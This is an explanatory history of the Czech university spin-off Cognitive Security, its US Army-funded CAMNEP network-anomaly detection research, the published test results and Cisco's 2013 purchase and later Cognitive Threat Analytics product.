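# Michal Pěchouček and Cognitive Security: a Czech university spin-off bought by Cisco

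## How Cognitive Security was founded, financed and sold

Cognitive Security was a small software company in Prague that detected attacks on computer networks by analysing how their traffic behaved. Researchers from the Czech Technical University in Prague (CTU) founded it in 2009 as a spin-off to sell technology that came out of university research. Cisco, the American network equipment maker, bought it in early 2013 and took on its staff.

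Martin Řehák founded the company to turn his CTU team's research into a commercial product, and ran it as chief executive. He had an engineering degree from the École Centrale Paris and a doctorate in artificial intelligence from CTU. These details come from a short biography that appears word for word in both SlidesLive's *Martin Řehák* and Cisco's *Martin Rehak*, so the two count as one account, most likely Řehák's own.

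His co-founder Michal Pěchouček is now the more prominent of the two. The Czech magazine E15 (2026) interviewed him in July 2026 as the recently appointed rector of the Czech Technical University (CTU). His CTU curriculum vitae, *Michal Pěchouček*, lists him as co-founder, chief scientific officer and board member of Cognitive Security from 2009 to 2013. He kept his university post throughout, still heading the Artificial Intelligence Center he had founded at CTU in 2000, and became a full professor in 2010. The company's technology grew out of his specialty, multi-agent systems, in which several programs ("agents") each work on part of a problem and exchange their results.

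### What the software examined

Computers exchange data in packets, small blocks that each carry the sender's and recipient's addresses. A flow is a one-way set of packets that share the same source and destination addresses, ports (numbers that identify the programs at either end) and protocol, within a time window. *Runtime Monitoring and Dynamic Reconfiguration for Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Rehák, Staab and colleagues, gives the usual window as one to five minutes. Loading a web page therefore produces at least two flows, one for the request and one for the reply. The record of each flow includes the addresses, the number of packets and bytes, and the duration.

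NetFlow is Cisco's format for such records. *Cisco Systems NetFlow Services Export Version 9* (Claise, 2004) describes how a router or switch groups the packets that pass through it into flows and sends the records to a separate machine, the collector. Network operators used these records for many purposes, including billing and capacity planning, so a security product that read NetFlow could use data that much existing equipment already produced.

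A NetFlow record shows which computers communicated and how much data they exchanged, but not the content. In the slides *CAMNEP Network Intrusion Detection System*, Rehak, Pevny and colleagues on the CTU team compared their work to analysing phone bills. Rehak, Pechoucek and colleagues (2008) point out in *CAMNEP* that a system that reads only packet headers can also analyse encrypted traffic.

Most security products of the time relied at least partly on signatures, which are patterns of known attacks that a product matches against traffic or files. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* gives the example of a known piece of malware that arrives as an e-mail attachment named "freepics.exe". A signature for that name catches the malware until the attacker renames the file "freepics2.exe". Signature-based detection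 is very effective against known threats but largely ineffective against new ones.

Behaviour-based detection, or network behaviour analysis, builds a model of expected traffic and reports departures from it. In an example from NIST, web use averages 13% of the traffic at a network's internet connection during working hours, and the system alerts an administrator when the share rises well above that. The method can detect attacks nobody has seen before, because an infected computer that suddenly opens large numbers of connections will stand out whatever the malware is.

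The weakness is that unusual traffic is often harmless. A maintenance job that moves large files once a month may not run while the system is learning what is normal, so it looks like an attack when it does. Reporting legitimate traffic as malicious is called a false positive, and missing an attack is called a false negative. Tuning a system to reduce one kind of error usually increases the other. An attacker can also mislead a system that keeps updating its model by starting with a little malicious activity and increasing it so slowly that the system comes to treat it as normal.

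Rehak and colleagues argue that systems in daily use should not accept more false positives in order to miss fewer attacks, because legitimate traffic vastly outnumbers attacks and even a low rate of false positives makes a system unusable. The example in the CTU slides by Rehak and colleagues is a network with a million flows every five minutes, where the goal is to give the administrator about ten incidents a day. A detector that misjudged only one flow in a thousand would flag about 1,000 legitimate flows every five minutes, or about 288,000 a day. The slides describe the administrator as the bottleneck, and the founders made reducing false positives their main technical problem.

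### The US Army contracts

Much of the money for this research came from the American military. Before the project that led to the company, the same CTU group had studied computer networks that several allied forces share. Such a network has no well-defined perimeter and no joint team to oversee it, and its devices belong to different partners. *Autonomous Protection Mechanism for Joint Networks in Coalition Operations*, by Rehák, Pěchouček and colleagues, presents that work and credits a contract from "ARL", the initials of the US Army Research Laboratory.

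The company's product descended directly from CAMNEP (Cooperative Adaptive Mechanism for Network Protection), a project CTU shared with the Institute of Computer Science at Masaryk University in Brno. It ran from January to December 2007 under US Army contract N62558-07-C-0001. Masaryk University's project description, *Cooperative Adaptive Mechanism for Network Protection*, describes the goal as a largely self-managing system for network operators' backbone links, the high-capacity lines that carry many customers' traffic. A group of specialised detection programs would jointly identify malicious traffic, with as few false positives and false negatives as possible.

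A second contract, W911NF-08-1-0250, paid for CAMNEP II from June 2008 to December 2009. Masaryk University's *Reflective-Cognitive Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* lists Pěchouček as the responsible person at CTU. The stated goal is almost word for word the same as the first project's, which suggests a continuation more than a new line of research. Masaryk University gives no sum for either contract.

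Besides the army's funding, Rehak and colleagues acknowledge two grants from the Czech Ministry of Education. Their 2008 paper also shows that the project was close to business before Cognitive Security existed. Two of the five authors, Pavel Čeleda and Pavel Minařík, listed companies as well as Masaryk University. Čeleda gave INVEA-TECH and Minařík gave Mycroft Mind. Rehak and colleagues ended by suggesting that their results mattered for industry as well as for research.

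The company started in 2009, and the second army contract ran until December of that year, so the research project and the company overlapped. The company later used the connection in its marketing. *Cognitive Security Company*, an entry in FemTech Health's business directory, appears to reproduce the company's own description, which says that its products were based on the latest research funded by the US Army. The directory is a weak source (it files the company under medicine), but the army contracts confirm the substance of the claim. However, the contracts paid for research and are not evidence that the army ever used CAMNEP to protect its own networks.

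### Investors, the university and the product

Venture capital funds, which buy shares in small companies in the hope of selling them later at a profit, provided at least some of the company's financing. The evidence is Řehák's biography from Cisco, which calls Cognitive Security a "VC-funded" spin-off but doesn't name the investors or give the amount.

Public money had paid for the research, which raises the question of what the Czech Technical University (CTU) received from the spin-off. CTU's current rules offer a comparison, but they don't establish the terms in 2009. The university now asks a new spin-off for a 10% licence fee on the intellectual property it transfers to the company, and for a 10% stake. It holds the stake as a minority partner, takes no part in management and cannot block decisions. It also advises researchers against founding a company before the technology has a clear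 use or at least a pilot customer.

Czech universities had no routine for creating spin-offs when Řehák and Pěchouček began. Brno Region's *Flowmon Networks* describes the founding of another Czech network-monitoring spin-off in 2007. Its founders negotiated for two years with the universities and with CESNET, the operator of the Czech academic network. The universities received 4% of the shares. One of those involved recalled that Czech universities then had almost no experience of commercial activity and that the founders had to persuade them that a spin-off was worthwhile. Cognitive Security started only two years later in the same line of business, and the probes that supplied CAMNEP with its traffic data were also called FlowMon.

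Customers could buy Cognitive Security's product as an appliance, a dedicated machine on the network, or as a virtual appliance that ran on hardware they already had. Other manufacturers could build it into their own products as a software module. According to the FemTech Health entry, the product needed only NetFlow records or their equivalent in IPFIX, the open standard that engineers developed from Cisco's format. The trade publication Converge Digest's *Cisco to Acquire Cognitive Security for Behavioral Analytics* (2013) gives much the same description, with the same misspelling, "molymorphic malware". Both evidently copied from the company's own text, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

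The company aimed these products at enterprises and at small and medium-sized businesses, according to FemTech Health, whose entry names no individual customers.

### The sale to Cisco

Cisco announced on 29 January 2013 that it intended to buy Cognitive Security. According to Cisco (2013), it completed the purchase on 25 February, and the company had 28 people. All of them were to join Cisco's Security Technology Group, led by Senior Vice President Chris Young.

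Neither side published the price. Silicon UK's *Cisco Continues Acquisition Spree With Cognitive Deal* reported that Cisco had not released the financial terms, and SiliconANGLE's *Cisco Actively Buying Enterprise Startups, Backs Away from Consumer Market* (2013) described the sum as undisclosed. Without the price, we can't calculate what the founders earned or how well the investors did. Cisco was buying many companies at the time and disclosed the price of at least one. According to Silicon UK, six days before Cisco announced the Prague deal, it said it would pay $475 million for Intucell, an Israeli company that made software for mobile networks. That same week, Cisco agreed to sell Linksys, its home networking business, as part of a retreat from consumer products.

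Hilton Romanski, Cisco's head of corporate business development, gave the official reasons for the deal in its announcement. He argued that mobile devices and cloud computing had changed the problem of security, and that attacks had become too targeted and complex for traditional products to handle. Cisco already collected information about threats from around the world. It wanted to combine this with Cognitive Security's analysis of activity inside a particular customer's network, and to feed both into a common "policy engine", software that sets the rules the network's devices enforce. The network could then act on anything odd that the Prague software detected.

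In a second statement, Cisco illustrated the need with the example of an employee whose own laptop or phone is infected outside the office and who then connects it to the company network. A firewall at the network's edge helps little, because the infected device is already behind it. Software that watches traffic inside the network may notice the device behaving abnormally and pass it on for further analysis. The CTU group had studied a similar problem for the military years before, when it worked on networks without a reliable boundary.

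The example is fair, but only if the infected device does something conspicuous. Rehak and colleagues were more careful in 2008, when they wrote that network behaviour analysis is not designed to catch stealthy attacks on single machines. It suits events that show up across a network, such as a computer contacting one address after another to find new victims. Malware that only copies a few documents from a laptop might leave the traffic statistics almost unchanged. Cisco also promised "a complete detection and mitigation solution" to customers who combined the software with firewalls and its other security tools. This was sales language, and it went well beyond anything the founders had written about their method.

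The software's use of NetFlow data probably also attracted Cisco, although Cisco did not mention this in its statements. Cisco had introduced the format and its own routers could produce it, so its existing customers already had much of the equipment needed to supply the data. Using that equipment would also fit with Cisco's wish to make the network itself part of the defence instead of selling customers another separate security box.

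The university connection was also part of the purchase. Cisco noted that Cognitive Security had long benefited from a joint research programme with CTU, and planned to extend the programme. In September 2013, Cisco and CTU issued a joint press release that again mentioned this long-term cooperation (Cisco, 2013). This suggests that Cisco was interested in more than the existing software.

Cisco's statements are good evidence for the dates of the sale, the size of Cognitive Security and the motives Cisco was willing to state publicly, but poor evidence for whether the technology worked. Cisco published no detection rate or false-positive count when it bought the company, and a large firm making many acquisitions can pay for a promising team as readily as for a finished product. The evidence on performance is in the experiments that Řehák, Pěchouček and their colleagues had been publishing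 since before the company existed.

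## How the detection method worked and what the tests found

Suppose a network carries 40,000 flows in five minutes, 400 of them malicious. A detector that catches 99% of the malicious flows and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones raises 396 correct alerts and 396 false ones (1% of 39,600), so half of its alerts are false. If only 40 of the flows are malicious, the same detector, with the same error rates, raises about 40 correct alerts and 400 false ones, so about nine in ten alerts are false.

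Statisticians call the failure to allow for this the base-rate fallacy. The CAMNEP team took the point from Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, who applied Bayes' theorem to security alarms. If I stands for an intrusion and A for an alarm, the probability that an alarm is genuine is

P(I|A) = P(I) × P(A|I) / [P(I) × P(A|I) + P(not I) × P(A|not I)]

When intrusions are rare, a detector's false alarm rate matters far more than its detection rate. Axelsson imagined a small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so only 2 records in 100,000 belong to an intrusion. For two thirds of its alarms to be genuine, even a detector that caught every intrusion could wrongly flag only about 1 legitimate record in 100,000. If a detector with the same false alarm rate caught just 70% of the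 intrusions, 58% of its alarms would still be genuine.

Nobody had tested how many false alarms security staff would tolerate, so Axelsson turned to studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested that most operators would have lost all faith in a system by the time half of its alarms were false.

### From packets to a trust score

Rehák and colleagues looked for a better way to combine four published detection methods instead of inventing a new one. According to *Adaptive Multiagent System for Network Traffic Monitoring* (Rehák, Pěchouček and colleagues, 2009), each method alone makes too many errors for most practical uses. However, the methods examine different features of the traffic, so they should tend to make different mistakes.

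The process starts with the probe, a device that reads packet headers on a network link at up to a gigabit per second in each direction. It sends flow records to a collector server, which computes summary statistics. Four detection agents then process each batch of flows. Two of them rely on entropy, a measure of how evenly values are spread. A computer that contacts only one port has zero entropy for destination ports, and one that tries a thousand different ports has a high value. García, Grill and colleagues (2014), in *An empirical comparison of botnet detection methods*, describe how the CTU team adapted the methods:

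- The MINDS agent counts how many flows share a source, a destination, or certain combinations of address and port, and compares the counts with past averages.
- The Xu agent computes the entropy of each computer's source ports, destination ports and destination addresses, and applies fixed rules to the results.
- The Lakhina entropy agent predicts those three entropies from past traffic and measures how far the real values depart from the prediction.
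- The Lakhina volume agent does the same for the number of flows, packets and bytes.

Each agent gives every flow an anomaly score between 0 (ordinary) and 1 (as anomalous as possible) and shares its scores with the other agents.

Each CAMNEP agent feeds all the scores into its own trust model, which works like a map on which similar flows lie close together. A flow's position depends partly on its own addresses, ports, protocol and size, and partly on the surrounding traffic as that agent measures it. Two flows that are close together on the MINDS map may therefore be far apart on the Xu map.

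A flow happens only once, so storing a trust value for each one would be pointless. The agent stores trustfulness, from 0 (complete distrust) to 1 (complete trust), at the centres of clusters of similar flows. When a new flow arrives with high anomaly scores, the trustfulness of nearby centres falls, and the closest centres change most. Grill (2016), in *Combining Network Anomaly Detectors*, a CTU doctoral thesis by a member of the team, writes out a closely related rule. Expressed as trustfulness, it is

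new value = (w × old value + k × flow's score) / (w + k)

Here w is the weight of the evidence already stored at the centre, and k is the flow's similarity to the centre, which shrinks towards 0 with distance. Suppose a centre has a trustfulness of 0.8 and a weight of 9, and a suspicious flow scores 0.1. If the flow lies right at the centre (k = 1), the centre's value falls to 0.73. If it lies further off (k = 0.1), the value falls only to 0.79. A hundred such flows at the centre would pull it down to about 0.16. Because the history of similar traffic outweighs a single odd flow, it takes a large, repetitive attack to lower the value this far.

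In the last step, each agent reads off a trustfulness for every flow from the nearby centres, and CAMNEP averages the agents' values. Some invented scores illustrate the effect:

| Traffic | MINDS | Xu | Lakhina entropy | Lakhina volume | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web use | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Busy web proxy | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| Port scan | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.25 |

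MINDS alone would rank the harmless proxy as more suspicious than the scan. The average puts the proxy back near normal traffic, and the scan stands out because all four agents rate it as untrustworthy.

The drawback is that CAMNEP treats an attack that only one method detects the same way it treats the proxy. Rehak and colleagues accepted that it would therefore miss some small attacks.

### How CAMNEP learned to tune itself

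A plain average ignores differences in how well the methods detect each type of attack. The team's slides, *Monitoring sítí pomocí NetFlow dat* ("Network monitoring using NetFlow data"), by Rehák, Bartoš and colleagues, rate the methods with stars for each type. TAPS, a scan detector the team added later, has five stars for scanning but two for attacks that flood a target with traffic. A variant of Xu that groups traffic by destination has five stars for floods and one for scans across many machines. The best combination depends on the attack and on the network's traffic, which changes from hour to hour.

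From 2009 the team had CAMNEP test itself while it ran. Rehák and colleagues inserted "challenges", flow records from known attacks and known harmless events, into the live data. The detectors could not distinguish these records from the rest and scored them as usual. The system then removed the challenges from the results and used their scores to check how well each way of combining the agents separated the attacks from the harmless events. It used the best combination for the next stretch of traffic and set the alarm threshold to minimise the expected loss from errors.

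This avoids the need for a fully labelled set of traffic from every customer's network, which would be slow and expensive to produce. A weakness is that the challenges come from past incidents, so the system tunes itself on known attacks even though its main attraction is that it can find unknown ones.

An attacker who understood the tuning might also try to manipulate it. CAMNEP draws its challenges at random, which makes its next configuration hard to predict. Řehák, Pěchouček and colleagues also modelled the choice of configuration as a series of two-player games between the system and an attacker. Řehák and Pěchouček listed both CTU and Cognitive Security as their affiliations on that work, so people at the company were still pursuing this line of research. The product description printed by Converge Digest also mentioned "game-theory techniques".

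### The tests of 2008

For their main test, Rehak and colleagues put one probe at the main gateway of a university campus and attacked a computer inside the network while normal traffic continued. They used nmap, a standard tool for mapping networks, to scan 1,024 ports on the target.

The results, which cover three of the four agents, closely resemble the invented example above. MINDS gave some harmless traffic, including file-sharing and web proxies, a lower trustfulness than the scan. After averaging, the scan formed a separate peak at around 0.4, and it was the only event that all three agents placed below 0.5. A smaller peak next to it, inside the main body of traffic, consisted mostly of the target's replies to the scan.

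The team then varied the technique, speed and order of the scans. All the agents consistently found scans of more than several hundred flows. Scans of 300 flows or fewer usually got a low average score too, but not low enough to distinguish them from normal traffic.

In a second 2008 paper, Rehak and colleagues also tested attempts to guess passwords and to identify a computer's operating system. They counted an attack as detected if its trustfulness was below 0.2, or more than one standard deviation below the average. CAMNEP consistently detected attacks of more than 400 flows in five minutes, or about 1% of the traffic.

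An attacker could stay under that limit by scanning slowly. At one port a second, a scan would produce about 300 flows in five minutes and cover a thousand ports in 17 minutes. The tests also don't show whether detection depends on the absolute number of flows or on their 1% share of the total. On the million-flow network the team used as an example elsewhere, 1% would be 10,000 flows.

The same paper reports a trial on real traffic without planted attacks. CAMNEP processed a 30-minute sample, and an experienced administrator spent more than a day analysing it by hand. Both found the most serious problems, which were computers under an attacker's control and a buffer overflow attack (one that feeds a program more data than it has room for). CAMNEP had slightly fewer false positives, but roughly half of the incidents each reported were false, out of a total of 17.

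Matching an expert's day of work within minutes is an achievement, but the sample is tiny, and judging one or two incidents differently would change the comparison. Half is also the level at which Axelsson expected operators to stop paying attention. Seventeen incidents in half an hour would come to about 800 a day, far above the team's goal of about ten, although many would presumably be repeats.

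Counted by traffic source, CAMNEP did about ten times better than any single method on both false positives and missed attacks. Comparing it with a plain average of the anomaly scores isolates the effect of the trust models. CAMNEP produced half as many false positives as the plain average and found more of the real attacks.

The slides by Rehák and colleagues break the gain down by stage, including the later self-tuning. Every stage found the same two real attacks, while false positives fell from 300 with a single method to 58 with averaged anomaly scores, 15 with averaged trustfulness and 5 with the self-tuned combination. Five of the seven alerts at the last stage were therefore still false. This is the clearest evidence that each layer helped, but it rests on only two attacks, and the slides don't describe the traffic or say who decided which alerts were false.

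### The botnet comparison of 2014

All these tests measured CAMNEP against its own parts or against one administrator. García and colleagues compared how well CAMNEP and two other systems, BClus and BotHunter, detected botnets, which are groups of infected computers that an attacker controls remotely. The researchers weren't neutral, because three of the four authors, including García, were affiliated with CTU, and the team described both CAMNEP and BClus as its own. BotHunter was the only system from outside the team.

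BClus groups traffic by source address and looks for clusters that resemble botnets it has been trained on. BotHunter looks for a sequence of events typical of an infection, such as a scan followed by a download. By this time CAMNEP had eight types of detector instead of four.

The team infected virtual computers on a university network with real malware and recorded their traffic along with the rest of the network's traffic. They used five of the recordings for the comparison. The scoring counted addresses instead of flows, restarted every five minutes, and gave more credit for early detection. The main result was the F-measure, which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of infected addresses found, and is 1 for a perfect system.

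| What the botnet did | Botnet's share of flows | CAMNEP | BClus | BotHunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent spam for six hours | 0.89% | below 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Sent spam for four hours | 0.85% | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Scanned mail servers | 0.22% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Scanned and cracked passwords | 0.10% | 0.08 | 0.14 | no detections |
| Sent spam from ten computers | 5.02% | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

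CAMNEP's false positive rate was under 0.5% in all five recordings, compared with 3% to 40% for BClus. But its highest detection rate was only about 9%, in the recording with ten infected computers. That was also the only recording in which the botnet produced more than 1% of the flows, the level at which detection had become reliable in 2008. Among the other four, CAMNEP's score doesn't rise with the botnet's share of traffic, so that share can't fully explain the results.

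The F-measure is an imperfect guide to how useful a detector would be in practice. García and colleagues included a dummy detector that labelled everything as a botnet. It would be useless to an administrator, yet it scored between 0.65 and 0.73, far above CAMNEP in every recording. It scored so well because they could only evaluate traffic they knew to be infected or harmless, and left out the background traffic of unknown status, which made up 90% to 96% of the flows in these recordings. This omission could also have helped CAMNEP, because any false alarms it raised in the background traffic were not counted. The scoring also required a new detection in every five-minute window, although one correct alert may be enough to lead an administrator to an infected machine.

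The most awkward result for CAMNEP's design came from the botnet that scanned mail servers. One of CAMNEP's detectors, which looks for unusual combinations of TCP flags (markers that open, manage and close a connection), scored 0.86 on its own, but the combined system scored 0.04. The other detectors had mostly failed to react, so combining the results diluted a correct alarm in the way it was meant to dilute false ones. With dozens of detector settings to choose from, one will always look good in hindsight, and the same detector scored only 0.20 on the six-hour spam recording. Still, Rehak and colleagues had predicted this kind of loss in 2008.

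Grill later tested CAMNEP on a CTU computer infected with Neris, the malware behind the spam recordings, and got what looks like a much better result. The measure was the probability that a random malicious flow gets a higher anomaly score than a random legitimate one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Smoothing the scores over similar past flows, by the rule given earlier, raised this probability from 0.69 to 0.87. This is compatible with the earlier finding because legitimate flows far outnumber malicious ones, so a system can rank most malicious flows above most legitimate ones and still have thousands of legitimate flows at the top of its list. A threshold strict enough to exclude those will miss most of the infection.

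### A design for large events, sold against targeted attacks

Apart from the BotHunter comparison, the published evidence comes from CAMNEP's developers testing their own work, mostly on university networks and with few attacks. It supports the claim that the combination cuts false positives, but gives much less support to the way the product was marketed.

According to the description in Converge Digest, the technology would fight "Advanced Persistent Threats" (long, targeted break-ins), trojans, and zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws still unknown to the software's maker. Cisco offered protection against advanced attacks "in near real-time". But in 2008, Rehak and colleagues had left targeted break-ins into single computers to other systems.

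The two positions partly overlap, because the team always meant CAMNEP to find computers that attackers had already taken over and were using to send spam, flood other machines or search for new victims.

Several things could have narrowed the gap between 2008 and the sale. Řehák and colleagues noted that company networks usually have fewer anomalies than campus networks. A weak signal might therefore stand out better on a company network. The self-tuning could have allowed a lower alarm threshold without too many extra false positives. The team also added detectors, including one called KGB, which Tomáš Pevný, Řehák and Grill presented in 2012 as a way to identify suspicious users in corporate networks. Richer data would have helped too. Cisco's later system read web proxy logs for this purpose, but Cognitive Security's product needed only NetFlow.

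It is not publicly known which of these improvements reached customers, or whether the commercial version ever caught a targeted attack. The closest available evidence is the 2014 comparison, which tested CAMNEP, a system Grill describes as the joint work of CTU and Cognitive Security. The tested version already included KGB and the self-tuning but still missed most of the activity of infected computers that were openly sending spam.

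## What Cisco built in Prague after the purchase

Cisco kept the Cognitive Security team in Prague and built a research and development centre around it. Pěchouček's curriculum vitae at the Czech Technical University in Prague lists him as the centre's founder and as its director from 2013 to 2016. He then worked as a strategist in the office of the chief technology officer at Cisco Security, according to the university's *Avast appoints CTU professor Michal Pěchouček as Chief Technology Officer* (2019). Řehák, the former chief executive, became a principal engineer in Cisco's security group. Petr Cernohorsky, who also joined Cisco through the purchase, managed the product that grew out of the team's work. Cisco placed the product among the "advanced threat solutions" of its Security Business Group.

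On 19 September 2013, Cisco and CTU announced a five-year research programme worth nearly €500,000. The university could apply for the money by proposing projects, at first in machine learning, data analytics and game theory for security, and in cloud and mobile computing. Students at the Faculty of Electrical Engineering could also apply to spend a year with Cisco's engineers in the United States, and two had already started in California. Christopher Young, who ran Cisco's security group, came to Prague to launch the programme, according to CTU's *Cisco Vice President has visited CTU in Prague*.

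The sum was modest, averaging less than €100,000 a year, probably enough for a few researchers. By comparison, the Research Centre of Informatics, which Pěchouček led at CTU from 2016, had a budget of 500 million crowns, or nearly €20 million. It is not publicly known which proposals Cisco accepted or how much it paid out. Shared staff were a stronger link, since several of the centre's researchers held posts at Cisco and CTU at the same time.

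### From an appliance to a cloud service

Cisco launched Cognitive Threat Analytics (CTA) in February 2014 and credited the product's algorithms to the group under Řehák and Pěchouček. Cognitive Security had sold an appliance that analysed NetFlow records on the customer's premises. CTA ran in Cisco's cloud instead, and customers bought it as an add-on to Cloud Web Security, a service that filtered their staff's web traffic.

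CTA also used different data, the logs of web proxies, which are servers that pass on web requests from a company's computers. According to Grill, each log entry holds the time, the network addresses, the full web address (URL), the type of file, the number of bytes and the name of the browser or other program that made the request. These logs are much more detailed than flow records but cover only web traffic. If an employee brought in an infected laptop, the example Cisco gave when it bought the company, CTA might detect the laptop contacting its controller over the web but would not detect it scanning the machines next to it.

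Cisco advertised that CTA would cut the time to discover a threat from weeks or months to minutes or hours. In September 2015, Řehák wrote in Cisco's *Cognitive Threat Analytics* that the team was finding tens of thousands of malware infections a day. Neither claim included the number of false alarms, so customers could not tell how many wrong alerts they would have to check.

Řehák argued that vendors tell customers little by merely claiming to use "advanced machine learning" or "big data", and that security companies should submit their methods to peer review. Cryptographers had long accepted that a good cipher must remain secure even when everyone knows how it works, and he wanted the same standard for threat detection. The team published a good deal. However, its tests used private logs from Cisco's customers, so outsiders could check the reasoning but not repeat the measurements.

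Cisco then connected CTA to more of its products. By 2015 CTA also worked with Cisco's Web Security Appliances and could read logs from other manufacturers' equipment. In June 2016 Cisco promoted it together with AMP for Endpoints, its software for protecting individual computers.

Another acquisition brought the technology back to flow records. In December 2015 Cisco completed its $452.5 million purchase of Lancope, an American company that also analysed network behaviour (Cisco, 2015). Lancope's product, Stealthwatch, collects NetFlow records. Cisco added CTA to Stealthwatch version 6.9 at no extra charge, initially to investigate traffic between the customer's network and the internet. In October 2017 Cisco announced new detectors for Stealthwatch's flow records, including one for malware that searches a network for Windows file-sharing services. These detectors let CTA look for some of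 the activity inside a network that proxy logs did not record.

Less than three years after buying Cognitive Security, a NetFlow analysis company in Prague, Cisco paid a large sum for another one, Lancope. The most likely explanation for the second purchase is that Cisco had wanted the Prague team's algorithms more than its product, and still needed an established system for collecting and displaying flows. Cisco has not given this explanation itself.

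### What changed from CAMNEP

Like CAMNEP, CTA combined many simple detectors and smoothed the result. By 2016 it had more than 30 detectors, compared with CAMNEP's 16, and processed over 10 billion log records a day.

Both systems had also moved away from the plain average of the detectors' anomaly scores, which could hide a correct alarm from a single detector. One of their new combinations took the midpoint between the average score and the highest score. If one detector gives an event a score of 0.9 and three others give it 0.1, the plain average is 0.3 but the midpoint is 0.6.

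The bigger change was the use of labelled data, which is traffic already identified as malicious or legitimate. CAMNEP had tuned itself with a small stock of recorded incidents. Cisco's cloud service received logs from many companies, and its analysts could search all of them for infections. Grill ran one set of experiments on more than seven billion web connections from 30 companies. The analysts had found 2,666 infected users and 825 families of malware, using public blacklists, reports from the companies' administrators and their own investigations.

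Grill used these labels to train a second combination of the detectors, weighting each one to put as many malicious events as possible in the highest-scoring 1%. He trained it on half of the data and tested it on the other half, then did the same for CAMNEP with NetFlow from the CTU network. The table shows the share of events in that top 1% that were malicious.

| How the scores were combined | CTA, web logs | CAMNEP, NetFlow |
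|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 17.9% | 0.9% |
| Average of each detector's ranking | 0.6% | 88.3% |
| Trained on complete labels | 100% | 98.3% |
| Trained on incomplete labels | 99.7% | 29.1% |

In the last row, the training data lacked some types of attack, and half of the remaining malicious examples had no label. CTA's result hardly worsened, probably because the malware in its data behaved similarly. CAMNEP's result fell sharply, which shows that training on known attacks may make the system worse at finding unknown ones. Grill therefore recommended running a trained and an untrained combination side by side.

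A random split is an easy test, because traffic from the same networks and infections can appear in both halves. Grill's final test of CTA was harder, using ten days of traffic from 44 other companies, recorded more than two years after the training data. Analysts had identified 19,218 users with unwanted software in this traffic. Only 12% of these cases were malware such as ransomware or password stealers, and 67% were adware, which makes money by showing advertisements.

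For malware, the average probability that CTA ranked a malicious event above a legitimate one rose from 0.74 with a single detector to 0.98 with the complete system. Without the trained combination, it reached 0.95. Training on labels therefore helped even with newer threats, but most of the gain came from combining and smoothing the scores, which CAMNEP already did. A system can score high on this measure and still give an administrator many false alerts, as CAMNEP's results showed.

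The smoothing came directly from CAMNEP's trust models. Grill, Pevný and Rehák published the simplified version in *Reducing false positives of network anomaly detection by local adaptive multivariate smoothing* (2017). Grill found that it improved the ranking of 75% of the malware samples in the 30 companies' logs.

Smoothing can also remove some persistent false alarms. On the CTU network, a software licence server had looked more suspicious than most attacks, and smoothing largely corrected this. A cloud service has an extra advantage because a program that is rare at one company may be common at others, where its ordinary scores bring down the average. But smoothing made some attacks harder to detect. The replies to a network scan come from many different computers and blend in with normal traffic, so averaging lowered their scores.

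### Recognising malware that changes its appearance

Labels in security go out of date quickly because attackers keep altering their malware. In *Optimized Invariant Representation of Network Traffic for Detecting Unseen Malware Variants*, Bartos, Sofka and Franc (2016) looked for properties of web traffic that stay the same when the details change.

The researchers grouped requests by user and website and measured 115 features of each request, such as the length of its URL. For each feature, they recorded how the values were distributed within the group and how much the requests differed from each other. Two versions of a virus called Sality show why the differences are useful. Five requests by one version had URLs of 45, 47, 45, 47 and 45 characters, while five by the other had URLs of 55, 55, 55, 53 and 53. A rule that looked for lengths of 45 to 47 would miss the second version. But in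 both versions, four of the ten possible pairs of requests have URLs of equal length and six have URLs that differ by two characters.

Bartos and colleagues used data collected from 80 companies between January and July 2015. They trained their classifier on 5,011 malicious groups from eight families of malware and 26,825 legitimate groups. They then tested it on 2,090 malicious groups from other families, mixed with 240,549 legitimate ones. The classifier found 67% of the malicious groups, while an unnamed but widely used signature-based product found 2%. Of the classifier's alerts, 90% were correct.

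This is the strongest published evidence that the Prague team could detect new malware in real company traffic, but it needs qualifying. Bartos and colleagues wrote in their summary that the system had detected 2,090 new variants, but that was the number of malicious groups in the test, and the system found 67% of them, or about 1,400. They also assumed that traffic was legitimate unless someone had identified it as malicious, so any infection that everyone had missed did not count against the system.

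The base-rate problem also applies to the 90% figure. At 90% precision, about 1,400 correct alerts come with roughly 156 false ones. If the same traffic had contained a tenth as many malicious groups, the classifier would have raised about 140 correct alerts and the same 156 false ones.

Encryption was another limit, because most of the features came from URLs, which are not visible in encrypted web traffic. Bartos and colleagues thought this acceptable because most malware still used unencrypted connections in 2016. In January 2018 Cisco published an article by Řehák and Blake Anderson on securing encrypted traffic, and in April it published one by Cernohorsky on the growth of encrypted malicious traffic.

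### Learning from whole computers

Labelling individual connections is slow and often impossible. Malware may contact google.com to check that it is online, and that request looks the same as an ordinary user's. *Discriminative models for multi-instance problems with tree-structure* (Pevný and Somol, 2017) avoids this problem by training a neural network with only one label per computer, infected or clean.

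Their network converts each web request into a set of numbers and combines the requests to each server into a description of that server. It then combines these descriptions into a description of the computer, and finally classifies the computer. The network learns which kinds of servers infected computers tend to visit, so nobody has to label the suspicious ones.

An administrator also needs to know why a computer has been flagged. Pevný and Somol removed servers from the computer's record one by one, each time choosing the one whose removal lowered the suspicion most, until the verdict changed to clean. They used the removed servers as the explanation. In one case the most important was the website of a comics podcast, which had been hacked and used to spread malware.

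The logs came from 500 large networks and provided far more data than a university network could. The training data covered about 20 million computers, 172,013 of them infected. The test covered about three million computers, of which around 3,000 were infected.

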